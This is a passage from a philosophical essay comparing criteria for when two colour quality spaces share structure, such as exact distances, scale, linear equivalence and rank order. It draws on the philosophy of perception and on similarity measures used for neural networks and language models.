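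Ann and Bob surely differ in some way, since Bob can see nine hues between two that Ann can only just tell apart. It is harder to say whether red itself looks different to them. On Rosenthal's account it does, because he identifies each quality by the stimuli it allows a person to distinguish from the closest neighbouring stimuli, and Bob's closest neighbours are ten times closer than Ann's. Rosenthal accepts that qualities differ slightly between people, and that one person's qualities vary over time with physical and psychological circumstances. If sameness of structure requires exact isometry, each of these small variations is a difference in structure. Under holism, someone who became worse at discriminating greens when tired would then see every colour differently.

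If Ann has exactly 20 hue qualities and Bob has 200, their qualities cannot be paired one-to-one, so the two rings do not match even up to scale. For complete sets of qualities built up in single JNDs, the two criteria are equivalent. The smallest distance in each set is 1, and a pairing that multiplied all distances by *c* would turn that 1 into *c*, so *c* must be 1. The criteria differ only when the comparison covers a shared sample of stimuli, such as 20 colour chips, or when the ring is continuous. Rosenthal allows a stimulus to belong to two overlapping sets of indistinguishable stimuli, which suggests that the steps can begin anywhere. On that reading, 20 and 200 are the lengths of the rings and do not determine how many qualities each contains.

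A JND count also mixes two quantities. Whether a person can tell two stimuli apart depends on how far apart the person's responses to them are and on how much each response varies from trial to trial. If Ann's responses varied ten times as much as Bob's, their counts could be 20 and 200 even though their internal distances were identical.

Rosenthal also cites experiments, described by the philosopher Diana Raffman, in which people judged slightly different colour samples to be identical, yet their performance on matching tasks reflected the difference. He concludes that discrimination is more fine-grained than what it is like for the subject. If so, some of Bob's 200 steps may make no difference to his experience. This suits Rosenthal's aim of defining mental qualities by their role in perception, but it weakens the case for using the JND as a unit of phenomenal character.

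### Regions instead of points

The difference between Ann and Bob might also lie in how precise their experiences are. Lee (2021), in *Modeling Mental Qualities*, argues that quality spaces made of points leave out precision. For example, a person sees an object as crimson in the centre of the visual field, but only as red, of no particular shade, at the edge. No single point in colour space represents the experience at the edge. Adding precision as an extra dimension would not help, because the model would still have to assign the experience one exact hue.

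Lee therefore represents each quality by a region (a set of points), with larger regions for less precise qualities. A model still specifies the points and their distances, along with which regions correspond to possible qualities and how large each region is. Lee leaves open whether these regions may have any connected shape, must be convex, or must be balls around a centre. If they must be balls, no experience can be precise in hue and imprecise in brightness.

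Distances between regions require some care. Taking the shortest distance between them fails because overlapping regions would be at distance zero, as if the two qualities were identical. Taking the average distance over all pairs of points fails because an imprecise quality would then lie some distance from itself. Lee's solution averages only over the parts that the regions do not share:

*qual*(A, B) = [*avg*(A, B∖A) · *μ*(B∖A) + *avg*(B, A∖B) · *μ*(A∖B)] / *μ*(A ∪ B)

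Here B∖A is the part of B outside A, A ∪ B is the two regions together, *avg* is the average distance, and *μ* is size. A separate score, *prec*(A, B), compares the precision of two qualities by dividing the size of the smaller region by the size of the larger.

Ann and Bob can share a hue ring of circumference 1 even if Ann's qualities are arcs one-twentieth of the ring long and Bob's are arcs one two-hundredth long. By Lee's formula, opposite hues are then about 0.483 apart for Ann and 0.498 for Bob, so red differs from green by nearly the same amount for both. Their precision score of 0.1 reflects a tenfold difference in how precisely they see each hue.

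On this account, Ann and Bob differ in structure even if we ignore scale. Doubling the ring also doubles the arcs, so 20 of Ann's arcs still fit around it without overlapping, and no uniform change of size turns her arcs into Bob's. Much of the intuitive support for exact distances is therefore support for including precision in the structure, which is possible under sameness up to scale, without an absolute unit.

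Lee expects precision to go with fineness of discrimination, and defines fineness by the largest number of non-overlapping regions a perceptual capacity provides. Noise is different from imprecision, as two imaginary perceivers show. Achilles looks ten times at a scarlet chip and sees scarlet, then crimson, then vermilion. Each of his experiences is precise, but his colour vision is noisy. Zagreus has the same experience every time, the vague red of peripheral vision. Discrimination tests might give the two similar scores, so a researcher who wants to know which regions a subject has must separate imprecision from noise.

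Regions do not entirely remove the question of scale, because doubling all the point distances doubles *qual*, although it leaves *prec* unchanged. Lee also assumes that modelling similarity requires a distance function, and acknowledges that the philosopher Joshua Gert disagrees.

### Halving every difference

The simplest argument for ignoring scale is that the unit of a quality space is conventional, like the choice between feet and inches when measuring a plank. Kleiner and Ludwig's example of a freely rescaled distance function shows only that earlier writers' conditions were too lax. It doesn't prove that scale makes no difference to experience, because a rescaled function could fail Kleiner and Ludwig's own test where the original passed.

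The example requires us to distinguish a change of unit from a change of size. Changing the unit gives new numbers to the same differences, and every criterion should allow it. Exact isometry forbids a change of size, which makes the differences themselves larger or smaller.

Suppose that overnight all the differences among someone's colour experiences shrank by half. If the smallest difference the person could detect stayed the same size, the hue ring would contain half as many distinguishable steps, and discrimination tests would reveal the change. A criterion that requires sameness only up to a common scale would also count this as a change in structure, provided the structure includes precision. If the smallest detectable difference also shrank by half, the person would distinguish the same stimuli as before and make the same comparisons among them. The person might still notice the change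 from memory, because the contrast between red and green would look weaker than it did the day before. But if the differences among remembered colours also shrank by half, memory would not reveal the change.

A defender of exact distances can argue from a case in which every colour is moved halfway towards a middle grey. Scarlet becomes dusty rose and white becomes pale grey, but the proportions between distances stay the same. Someone who had only ever seen these colours would seem to live in a drabber world than ours, yet the two worlds count as alike under sameness up to scale. The structuralist replies that dusty rose looks drab to people who also see scarlet. For someone whose most vivid red it is, it occupies the place that scarlet occupies for us. A reader who still thinks this person's world would be drabber is relying on something that neither comparison nor discrimination could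 detect. That intuition supports intrinsic qualities at least as much as it supports exact distances.

Comparison with other senses might reveal a change in scale. If the distances between colours shrank and those between sounds did not, two colours that used to contrast as strongly as two notes would now seem to contrast less. This comparison requires a single scale for both senses. Suppose Ann and Bob can each distinguish 100 steps of pitch. If every sense may have its own scale, they match in both hue and pitch. If a single factor has to cover all their experiences, they do not match, because hue requires a factor of 10 and pitch a factor of 1.

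Counting JNDs does not settle which rule is right. Rosenthal argues that no stimulus for one sense is ever a JND from a stimulus for another, because people could tell the two apart however close they were physically, and he uses this to define the senses. The method therefore gives distances only within each sense. Nothing in it shows that a difference of 30 JNDs in hue feels as large as a difference of 30 JNDs in pitch, though one could still declare the two equal.

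If people experience some differences in colour as larger than some differences in sound, a structuralist should include those comparisons in the structure, and a separate scale for each sense would discard them. If people do not, a common scale adds comparisons that are not part of experience. Hue and lightness should share a scale for the same reason, since people do compare differences in hue with differences in lightness, as when they judge whether a pink is more like a red or a white. The question arises again for Lee's precision scores, because Lee thinks that qualities from different senses can be equally precise. Comparing the size of a colour region with that of a pitch region requires either a common unit or expressing each as a share of its own space.

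### Whether people experience amounts of difference

In the preprint of their paper, Kleiner and Ludwig raise a more radical objection, that experience has no distances at all, whether exact or up to a common scale. Their general test requires everything in a structure to correspond to some aspect of experience, and they apply it to distance functions. A distance function assigns a real number to each pair of qualities, so the real numbers are part of the structure. Mathematicians usually construct a real number as a class of infinite sequences of fractions, and Kleiner and Ludwig see nothing in experience that could correspond to such a class.

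Kleiner and Ludwig then try a more modest distance that uses only whole numbers. Colours are ordered by their similarity to a reference colour, and the distance between two colours is the number of steps between them in that order. This distance passes the test only if some aspect of experience involves two colours and a number, and changes exactly when the number no longer fits the colours. The only candidate is an experience of the two colours as being that many degrees apart. Kleiner and Ludwig doubt that anyone has such experiences, since people experience colours as more or less similar but not as, say, seven degrees apart. They conclude that distances are a tool for describing experience and not part of it.

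Kleiner and Ludwig's formula for the whole-number distance gives a proper distance only when there are no ties. If orange and purple are equally similar to red, neither comes before the other in the order, and the formula puts them infinitely far apart. Yet each may be only a few steps from some third colour, which breaks the triangle inequality. The main objection does not depend on this formula, since any numerical distance would need the same kind of aspect.

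The argument from the construction of real numbers proves too much, since planks have lengths even though no plank contains a class of infinite sequences either. Lee makes a related point about mass. Physicists represent mass with real numbers, even though some values may belong to no possible object if there are only finitely many kinds of particle. In both cases the numbers stand for relations among the things measured, and the numbers used for distances between colours could do the same.

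The argument that nobody experiences a number of degrees is stronger, but it counts mainly against exact isometry. Proportions can rest on comparisons between differences. For example, the step from red to orange may look as large as the step from orange to yellow. This relation among colours involves no number, so if people do experience such comparisons, it could pass Kleiner and Ludwig's test in the same way as relative similarity. Where the space has midpoints, Le Gouic's theorem then recovers all the distances up to a common factor. The numbers would represent comparisons that people experience, and only the choice of unit would have no counterpart in experience.

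Rosenthal could reply differently. He derives distances from what people can discriminate, so he does not need people to experience the number of JNDs. This defends the JND as a measure of perceptual capacity, but it does not show that the number of JNDs is part of phenomenal character. His own view that people can discriminate more than appears to them makes that harder to show.

The published version (*Synthese*, March 2024) omits the argument and its conclusion that metric spaces are not structures of experience. Kleiner and Ludwig still discuss the problem of rescaling, but their only worked examples are now relative similarity and topology. The omission does not show that they changed their minds, since Kleiner still rejects counted steps in his own paper of the same year. But the full case against distances is in the preprint, and the published definition leaves open whether metric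 spaces are structures of experience.

### Procrustes distance and centred kernel alignment

Researchers who compare networks face the same choice about scale when they pick a measure. Let *X* be a table of one system's responses, with a row for each stimulus and a column for each dimension, and let *Y* be the corresponding table for the other system. Both tables are centred so that every column averages zero. The size of a table, ‖*X*‖, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

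Where *Q* is a rotation or reflection, the Procrustes distance is

*P*(*X*, *Y*) = min ‖*X* − *YQ*‖, taken over all *Q*

The square of the distance equals ‖*X*‖² + ‖*Y*‖² − 2*s*, where *s* is the sum of the singular values of *X*ᵀ*Y*. These values measure how strongly the two systems vary together along matched directions. If one system has fewer dimensions, its table is padded with columns of zeros. The distance is zero exactly when a rotation or reflection carries one set of points onto the other. It also depends on scale. If *Y* is *c* times *X* for some positive *c*, the distance is |*c* − 1| · ‖*X*‖. Dividing each table by its norm beforehand removes this dependence.

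In centred kernel alignment, the entries in each system's table of similarities are the dot products between its responses. Kornblith and colleagues start from a quantity called the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which for plain dot products and *n* stimuli is

HSIC = ‖*Y*ᵀ*X*‖² / (*n* − 1)²

Rotating either system leaves HSIC unchanged, but doubling one system's responses multiplies it by four. Dividing by the value that each system obtains when compared with itself removes the effect of scale:

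CKA = ‖*Y*ᵀ*X*‖² / (‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖ · ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖)

The result lies between 0 and 1. It equals 1 when the two tables of dot products are proportional, which means the distances agree up to a common scale.

The 3-by-4 rectangle from the previous section shows how the measures behave. Each row compares the original rectangle with a changed copy.

| Change | Procrustes distance | HSIC | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
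| Rotating the rectangle | 0 | 37.4 | 1 |
| Doubling both coordinates | 5 | 149.8 | 1 |
| Doubling the first coordinate only | 3 | 64.4 | 0.80 |

By Procrustes distance, the rectangle is closer to the copy with one side stretched than to the copy with the same proportions and twice the size. CKA reverses this order. A researcher comparing two networks to find which has the more human-like colour space could therefore get opposite answers depending on whether the measure counts differences in scale. HSIC is sensitive to scale but is not a test of exact isometry, since it scores the doubled copy higher than an exact match.

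Kornblith and colleagues assume, without argument, that a similarity index should ignore uniform scale. This is reasonable for their purpose, which was to find corresponding layers in networks trained from different random starting points. They also test a version of CKA that replaces the dot product with a similarity that falls off with distance, at a rate set by a parameter called the bandwidth. A fixed bandwidth would act as a unit of distance, so doubling all the responses would change the score. They instead set the bandwidth to a fraction of the median distance between examples, so it scales with the data.

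### A network without noise

Comparing a person's exact distances with a network's requires a common unit. The person's distances might be in just-noticeable differences (JNDs) and the network's in units of activation. Later layers can often compensate for a change in the size of the activations, so that the output stays the same. The obvious remedy is to measure the network's distances in JNDs too.

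The usual definition of a just-noticeable difference (JND) relies on percentages over repeated trials, which makes it hard to apply to most trained networks. These networks are deterministic when they run, so two images produce different internal states either on every trial or on none. If any difference between states counts as a discrimination, the number of steps depends mostly on the image format. Ordinary 24-bit colour has 1,530 fully saturated hues at full brightness, and a network that gave each its own state would have a hue ring of 1,530 steps.

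An experimenter can create a threshold by adding random noise to a network's internal states. Suppose the noise has standard deviation *σ*, is equally strong in every direction, and makes two states just distinguishable when they are *kσ* apart, where *k* depends on the chosen percentage of correct trials. Two states at distance *D* are then *D*/(*kσ*) JNDs apart, so halving *σ* doubles every distance in JNDs. The same network can have a ring of 20 steps like Ann's or 200 steps like Bob's, depending on the *σ* the experimenter picks. If the experimenter picks *σ* to fit the human data, the test of exact isometry becomes a test of sameness up to scale.

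Human JNDs also depend partly on convention, since 50% and 75% thresholds give different counts. But the same percentage can be used for Ann and Bob, and their noise is a fact about their nervous systems, whereas someone has to add the network's noise. The amount could be set by an independent standard, such as making the network misrecognise objects as often as people do. Its colour distances could then match or fail to match the human ones, but a different task might give a different unit. It also matters where the noise is added, because noise in the image passes through layers that amplify it more in some directions than in others, which can change the shape of the resulting space as well as its size.

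Behaviour is a second source of JNDs. Many language models choose their words at random according to probabilities, so a model that sees the same two colour samples repeatedly may answer "same" on some trials and "different" on others. If these are the only possible answers, the probability of "different" is 1/(1 + *e*^(−*a*/*T*)), where *a* is the model's score for "different" minus its score for "same", and *T* is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice is. For a 75% threshold, *a* has to reach about 1.1 times *T*, so changing the temperature changes the JND. For a 50% threshold, *a* only has to reach zero, whatever the temperature, but the JND still depends on how readily the model says "different", which may vary with the wording of the question. In either case, the JND reflects both the model's internal states and the process that turns them into answers.

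Lee's example of Zagreus suggests that noise may not be necessary for a unit of distance. Zagreus has perfectly reliable colour vision, but each of his experiences leaves a range of shades open. A network that rounded every hue to the nearest of 20 internal codes would likewise discriminate 20 hues without any randomness, and its design would set the unit. In a network whose states vary continuously, the range has to come from something else, such as which colours later layers treat alike. Different later layers may group colours differently, so the unit would again depend on which layer the researcher chooses.

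## Invertible linear maps and what can be read out

The case for linear equivalence starts from the fact that most layers of a neural network begin by computing weighted sums of the activations they receive. They do not measure how far apart two states are. If later layers can use two sets of states in exactly the same ways, any difference between the distances in one set and those in the other looks like a mere difference in notation.

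### The rewriting argument

Let *h* be a layer's state, written as a list of activations, and let *W* be the weights of the next layer, which therefore receives *Wh*. Now replace every state *h* with *Ah*, where *A* is any invertible matrix, and replace *W* with *WA*⁻¹. The next layer receives

(*WA*⁻¹)(*Ah*) = *W*(*A*⁻¹*A*)*h* = *Wh*

Nothing changes from this point on, so each input still produces the same output as before. Klabunde and colleagues credit the argument to Raghu and colleagues, who concluded that a similarity measure should be unaffected by invertible linear maps.

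Uniform rescaling is the case where *A* multiplies every activation by the same number and the next layer's weights are divided by that number. Anyone who ignores scale because later layers can compensate for it needs a reason not to ignore every other invertible linear map, since later layers can compensate for those in the same way.

The argument also shows that linearly equivalent systems carry the same linearly decodable information. If a weighted sum of the activations in *h* gives the lightness of a colour, another weighted sum of the activations in *Ah* gives it too. *Interpreting Encoding and Decoding Models* (2018) explains that neuroscientists care about what a linear decoder can extract from a brain area because a single downstream neuron can extract it too, by computing a weighted sum of its inputs.

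Suppose a system represents each of three colours with two activations, and the next layer adds the two. Let *A* leave the first activation alone and add three times the first to the second. The next layer then has to subtract twice the first activation from the new second activation to get the original sum.

| Colour | Old state | New state | Old readout (first + second) | New readout (second − 2 × first) |
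|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | (1, 1) | (1, 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Orange | (2, 1) | (2, 7) | 3 | 3 |
| Purple | (1, 3) | (1, 6) | 4 | 4 |

The readouts are the same after the change, but two of the three distances are different. The distance from red to orange rises from 1 to 3.16, the distance from orange to purple falls from 2.24 to 1.41, and the distance from red to purple stays at 2. Red's nearest neighbour is now purple instead of orange, and the ranking of the three pairs by distance is reversed.

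The argument is most persuasive when the system reports on similarity. If it used to answer "orange" when asked whether orange or purple is more like red, it will still do so, because nothing after this layer has changed. A structuralist who derives phenomenal character from the distances in this layer would have to hold that red now looks more like purple to the system, even though everything it says and does is unchanged.

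Separately trained networks also seem to be related in roughly this way. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (Godfrey, Brown and colleagues, 2022) builds on experiments in which researchers took two networks with the same design but different random starting points, and joined the early layers of one to the later layers of the other through a single linear layer. The combined network lost almost no accuracy.

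### The output layer of a language model

The rewriting argument applies to the last step of a language model. The model turns the text so far into a context vector *λ*, and it has a vector *γ* for each token, a word or part of a word that could come next. The dot product of *λ* and *γ* is the token's score, and a fixed formula converts the scores into probabilities. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that multiplying every *γ* by an invertible matrix *A* and every *λ* by (*A*⁻¹)ᵀ leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The model's predictions therefore do not determine which tokens' vectors lie close together. For any three tokens whose vectors are not in a straight line, some choice of *A* makes any given pair the closest.

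Earlier theorems showed that models that make the same predictions must be linearly equivalent in this layer if they have the same number of dimensions and meet a diversity condition, which requires the context vectors, and also the differences between token vectors, to span the whole space. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) works out what happens when these conditions aren't met. Suppose one model's context vectors fill three dimensions but its token vectors all lie in a plane. The component of a context vector at right angles to that plane never affects a prediction. Another model could spread its contexts differently in that direction, or lack the direction altogether, and still make the same predictions. Identical predictions then guarantee only that the parts of the vectors that affect the dot products are linearly related. If sameness of behaviour is the reason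 for adopting linear equivalence, it also supports a looser criterion that ignores unused dimensions.

Park, Choe and Veitch (2024), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, supply the missing geometry by choosing an inner product, which defines lengths and angles in a space. They want concepts that can vary independently, such as a word's language and whether it refers to a man or a woman, to be at right angles. They define the inner product of *x* and *y* as *x*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*y*, where *C* is the covariance matrix of the token vectors, which describes how the vectors spread out in each direction. Every token in the vocabulary counts equally, as *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) explains. Multiplying every token vector by *A* turns *C* into *ACA*ᵀ, and *A* cancels out of the inner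 product, so distances under this inner product are the same in all linearly equivalent versions of the model.

If a structuralist accepts the rewriting argument in this way but tries to keep distances, those distances will depend on the vocabulary. Adding ten thousand chemical names would change *C*, and could change whether red is closer to orange or to pink.

Researchers also dispute how much the geometry reveals about concepts. Park and colleagues report evidence for their account in LLaMA-2, and a follow-up, *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, extends it to more than 900 concepts in Gemma and LLaMA-3. Golechha and colleagues reply in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that the right angles and other shapes turn up "practically everywhere", even where they should not. As Yao, Li and Liu (2026) summarise in *The Linear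 Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, this happens because directions in a high-dimensional space tend to be nearly at right angles anyway, and rescaling the space by its own spread can produce the same pattern.

### Which maps a layer can undo

The rewriting argument requires the next step to be linear, but many steps in a network are not. For example, a ReLU step keeps positive activations and replaces negative ones with zero, so it sends both (−1, −2) and (−2, −1) to (0, 0). If a half-turn comes first, the two states become (1, 2) and (2, 1), which ReLU leaves unchanged. Restoring the original result would require the next layer's weights to include a matrix that sends both states to zero, and the only such matrix sends every state to zero.

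A map can pass through a nonlinear step if applying it before the step gives the same result as applying some invertible matrix after the step. Godfrey and colleagues work out which maps can do this for each of several nonlinear steps. The table gives three of their results and one for normalisation.

| Step that follows the state | Maps that later weights can undo |
|---|---|
| None, or another linear step | Every invertible linear map |
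| Dividing each state by its length | Rotations, reflections and uniform scaling |
| ReLU | Reordering the units and multiplying each by its own positive number |
| Sigmoid, which squeezes each activation to between 0 and 1 | Reordering the units |

Many language models normalise their states by length before each layer. Stretching one axis lengthens some states more than others, and once the network has divided each state by its new length, no single matrix can restore the originals. Normalisation therefore allows only maps that change all lengths by the same factor, the same maps that sameness up to scale allows. GELU, a smoothed version of ReLU, allows at most reordering and separate scaling of the units, according to *Relative Representations* (2024). Shortcut connections, which add an earlier layer's state to a later one, restrict the maps further, because the same map must apply to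 both layers.

Godfrey and colleagues tested the ReLU result on a small five-layer image classifier. They changed one layer's states just before the ReLU step, either by a random rotation or by randomly reordering and rescaling the units. They then froze the network up to that layer and trained the later layers for another 50 passes through the data. The rotations reduced accuracy much more than the reordering and rescaling did, even though a rotation preserves every distance between states.

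This is awkward for a structuralist whose rule is that any difference later layers can undo is only a difference in notation. Just before a ReLU step, the rule would count two sets of states as different structures when one is a rotation of the other, even though all their distances match. It would also count two sets as the same structure when one is the other with each unit rescaled separately, even though their distances differ. The rule gives linear equivalence only where the next step is linear, and a different criterion at other layers. Two models could then have the same colour structure at one layer and different ones at the next.

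Some parts of a language model do allow full linear freedom. Attention, the step that sets how much each earlier token contributes to the processing of the current one, takes dot products between vectors called queries and keys. Yao and colleagues show that a matching map of the keys cancels any invertible linear map of the queries, although some ways of encoding word order restrict which maps can be used. The function the model computes therefore does not determine the distances between keys. This change does not affect distances in the residual stream, the running state to which each layer adds its result.

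Yao and colleagues consider the objection that training produces one particular set of weights, whose geometry is a fact about that system. They agree, but reply that the geometry is a fact about those weights and how they arose, and that researchers must show that it recurs across training runs before attributing it to anything more general.

The objection matters more for structuralists than this reply suggests. If experience depends on a system's actual states and not only on the function it computes, two systems with the same function can differ in phenomenal character. The rewriting argument supports a conclusion about experience only if whatever makes no difference to later processing also makes no difference to what an experience is like. Someone who believes that the similarity relations among sensory states directly fix phenomenal character has no reason to accept this condition.

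### Processes that use distances

Even with that premise, linear equivalence is too loose if later processing uses distances. *Interpreting Encoding and Decoding Models* lists another readout that a single neuron could perform, a radial basis function, whose response typically grows as the state gets closer to a stored pattern. A system could use such a readout to generalise to similar cases. Suppose the system in the first example learns that red berries are poisonous, and extends the lesson to another colour with strength *e*^(−*d*), where *d* is that colour's distance from red. With the old states, the strength is 0.37 for orange berries and 0.14 for purple ones. With the new states, it is 0.04 for orange and still 0.14 for purple, so the system now avoids purple berries more strongly than orange ones.

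Yao and colleagues describe a real case with the same structure. KeyDiff saves memory in language models by discarding stored keys based on how closely they point in the same direction. Two models that give identical outputs can discard different tokens once an engineer adds KeyDiff, because the map between the models changes the angles between keys.

A defender of linear equivalence can reply that the readout could undo *A* before measuring distances, and the system would then generalise from red to orange again. But it would do so using the old distances, so the structure that explains its behaviour still includes distances. The system just stores the rule for computing them outside its states.

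Geometry matters even to linear readouts when there is noise or further learning. In the colour example, suppose independent noise of the same strength affects both activations. The noise in the new readout is about 1.6 times as strong as in the old one, because the new weights are larger, while the colours are still 1 apart. So the old and new states carry exactly the same information only if there is no noise or if the noise undergoes the same map as the states. Kornblith and colleagues also point out that learning with the usual training method is fastest along the directions in which the states vary most. An invertible linear map can change which directions those are, so two systems that behave identically now may behave differently after the same further training.

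Fleming and Shea's core claim in *Quality space computations for consciousness* (2024) is that the distance in neural activation space between the activity patterns that realise two experiences accounts for how similar the experiences are. They distinguish two views of how similarity relations contribute to phenomenal character. On the first view, a person experiences only relations between qualities that are present, such as the contrast between two colours in view. On the second, as in phenomenal holism, the whole space affects what each experience is like, so changing the space would change an experience even if an experimenter recreated the same local pattern of activity.

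Fleming and Shea cite an experiment by Song and colleagues as intriguing evidence for the second view. Training intended to strengthen the connections between two points in people's visual field also changed how far apart other, untrained points looked. This suggests that people can experience changes of distance in visual space, though the result does not isolate a linear map. Under linear equivalence, a uniform sideways stretch of the whole visual field would count as no change in structure, even though it turns every circle into an ellipse.

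A better test might come from the prefrontal cortex, where the dimensions that encode a stimulus can shrink or lengthen greatly depending on which features matter for the current task. If the whole pattern only stretches along one dimension, the states before and after are linearly equivalent. On some theories, including Rosenthal's, sensory information becomes conscious only when a further state represents it in full, and the character of the experience depends on that further state. If prefrontal activity plays this role, linear equivalence predicts that stretching alone leaves character unchanged, whereas a criterion based on proportions between distances predicts a change. Fleming and Shea regard the matter as open but mention evidence that people's similarity judgments shift with attention and task. On theories that place the basis of colour experience in the sensory areas, prefrontal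 stretching would show little about character.

### More dimensions than colours

Another problem with linear equivalence arises when there are few stimuli. Kornblith and colleagues prove that a similarity index that ignores invertible linear maps cannot tell most sets of states apart if a system has at least as many dimensions as there are stimuli. Let *X* and *Y* be tables of two systems' states, with a row for each of *n* stimuli and a column for each of *p* dimensions. Suppose that replacing *X* with *XA* never changes the index's score, for any invertible matrix *A*. If both tables have rank *n*, meaning that no row is a weighted sum of the others, then *X* and *Y* get the same score when compared with any third system.

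The proof constructs a suitable *A*. Because the *n* rows of *X* are independent, one can add *p* − *n* further rows to make a square, invertible table *X′*, and extend *Y* to *Y′* in the same way. Let *A* = *X′*⁻¹*Y′*, which is invertible and satisfies *X′A* = *Y′*. The first *n* rows of that equation give *XA* = *Y*, so the index cannot distinguish the two tables.

If shifts of the origin do not count either, *n* − 1 dimensions are enough. Three colours in a plane meet that condition, since a linear map followed by a shift can turn any triangle into any other. That is why the first example could reverse the ranking of distances.

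Three language models could each represent 100 colours as states with 4,096 dimensions. The first arranges the colours much as people do. The second assigns each colour a random state. The third uses the first model's states but shuffles them, so that red produces the state that green produces in the first. If the 100 states in each model are linearly independent, all three models are linearly equivalent, even when the comparison matches each colour with itself. The criterion then tests little more than whether the models have the same number of colours, which makes it vulnerable to Newman's objection.

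If *C* in the inner product that Park and colleagues use comes from the 100 colour states themselves, no invertible linear map changes the resulting distances. The distances are also all equal, so red is as far from orange as from green.

Independence is a weak requirement. A model's states might vary a great deal along three directions that track hue, saturation and lightness, and a thousandth as much along 97 others. The arrangement would be three-dimensional for almost every purpose, but the states could still be independent, because linear equivalence ignores the size of the variation.

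The theorem is also a problem for Brouwer and Heeger's comparison of V1 and V4, which used only eight colours. A brain scan records activity at far more than eight points in each region, so the eight average patterns in each region can be linearly independent. If they are, an invertible linear map between the spaces they span turns the V1 patterns into the V4 patterns. V1 and V4 would then count as having the same structure under linear equivalence, but the case for V4 depends on a difference between them.

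Some uses of the criterion remain nontrivial despite the theorem. For example, two people's three-dimensional colour spaces can easily fail to be linearly equivalent for 100 colours. But when a person's colour space is compared with a model's internal states, and the model's 100 states are linearly independent, the result does not depend on how the model arranges colours. Strict linear equivalence always fails, because the states span far more than three dimensions. A weaker criterion, which requires only that some linear readout of the states give the human coordinates, is always met, and another readout gives the same coordinates with the colours shuffled.

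Kornblith and colleagues also trained ten image classifiers with the same ten-layer design from different starting points, and tested whether a similarity index could match each layer in one network with its counterpart in another. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which is unaffected by invertible linear maps, was right at most 11% of the time, while centred kernel alignment (CKA), which is affected by them, was right 99% of the time.

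### Repairs and what they cost

The most direct fix is to use more stimuli. With enough of them, a linearly invariant measure such as CCA can be informative. Kornblith and colleagues compared translation networks on 75,804 tokens, far more than the number of dimensions in each layer. CCA found the matching layer 85 to 95% of the time, depending on where in the layer they read the states, and linear CKA did so 74 to 96% of the time.

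For the model with 4,096 dimensions, researchers would need more than 4,097 colours. Five thousand colours form about 12.5 million pairs, far too many for people to compare, although experimenters could estimate most of the similarities from a sample. Some subjects may have too few qualities for the test. If Ann has exactly 20 hue qualities, and her brain realises them as 20 independent patterns of activity, her hue patterns are linearly equivalent to any other 20 independent patterns. A researcher can restrict the test to cases with enough stimuli, but a metaphysical structuralist who applies the criterion to neural states still has to say what fixes the character of Ann's experiences.

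Researchers can use held-out prediction to try to penalise maps that succeed only because they have many adjustable weights. They fit a linear map to some of the colours and test it on the rest. Suppose a set of weights fits 80 training colours exactly, and the state for an 81st colour is linearly independent of theirs. Some direction is then perpendicular to all 80 training states but not to the new one. Adding a multiple of that direction to the weights preserves the 80 fits and can give the 81st colour any value. The training colours alone do not determine the prediction, so the researcher has to add a rule for choosing among the perfect fits. The usual rule picks the smallest weights, but an invertible linear map of the states can change which fit has the smallest weights. Held-out prediction therefore preserves linear invariance only when the training states span the whole space, which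 again requires many stimuli.

Regularised maps build the preference for small weights into the fitting itself. Yao and colleagues note that the usual penalty, on the sum of the squared weights, reduces the maps that a linear readout can ignore from all invertible linear maps to those that preserve distances. Kornblith and colleagues examine a regularised version of CCA that gives each direction in a system's states the weight

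*λ* / (*λ* + *κ*)

where *λ* here measures how much the states vary in that direction and *κ* is the strength of the penalty. With no penalty, all directions count equally, as in ordinary CCA. With *κ* = 10, a direction with *λ* = 1,000 has a weight of 0.99 and one with *λ* = 0.1 has a weight of 0.01. As *κ* grows without limit, the measure, once normalised, turns into linear CKA, which depends on proportions between distances. Kornblith and colleagues decided against using the regularised measure because its settings make it less clear what "similarity" means. A structuralist would also have to explain why the character of someone's experience depends on one value of *κ* and not another.

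An interest in what can be read out does not require linear equivalence either. Harvey and Lipshutz (2024) show in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* that CCA and CKA both measure how well the best linear readouts of two systems agree, averaged over many possible decoding tasks. They also show that the Procrustes distance sets an upper limit on how far apart those readouts can be. A structuralist who thinks that character depends on what later processes can extract could therefore choose a criterion that preserves the proportions between distances, or even the distances themselves.

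## Rank order of similarities

Someone who looks at a red, an orange and a purple chip may see that the red looks more like the orange than like the purple, but hardly anyone sees that it looks 1.7 times as similar. The case for rank-order equivalence is that people experience the order of similarities, while the researcher who builds a colour space from their comparisons supplies the distances. The square roots of those distances would fit the comparisons equally well, because they come in the same order. If only what people experience belongs to the structure of experience, two colour spaces that rank all pairs of colours in the same order of similarity have the same structure.

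Rank order also needs no unit, so a researcher can compare human judgments with a network's activations without adding noise to the network. And it can distinguish between linearly equivalent systems. The three language models imagined in the previous section, with human-like, random and shuffled arrangements of 100 colours, were all linearly equivalent, but they would almost certainly rank the 4,950 pairs of colours differently by similarity.

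### Relative similarity as part of experience

Kleiner and Ludwig defend the premise that comparisons are part of experience. Their example uses two colour chips that vary and a reference chip that stays fixed. The order of the colours by similarity to the reference passes their test, because any change that breaks the order also removes the experience of it. They write *a* < *b* when *a* looks less similar to the reference than *b* does, and treat this relation as a strict partial order.

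The meaning of "less similar" guarantees two of the three properties of such an order: no colour comes before itself, and no two colours each come before the other. Kleiner and Ludwig assume the third, transitivity (if *a* < *b* and *b* < *c*, then *a* < *c*), because ordinary language suggests it. In the preprint, they add that the question of transitivity shows how a mathematical approach might identify details of experience that ordinary language is too imprecise to capture.

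No single experience in the example could confirm transitivity, because only two chips vary and the rule concerns three colours. A subject might see *a* as less similar to the reference than *b*, then *b* as less similar than *c*, and then *c* as less similar than *a*. Kleiner and Ludwig allow that the relation could still be a structure of experience in that case, though not a partial order. But it could not be a ranking by distance, because *a* would have to be farther from the reference than itself.

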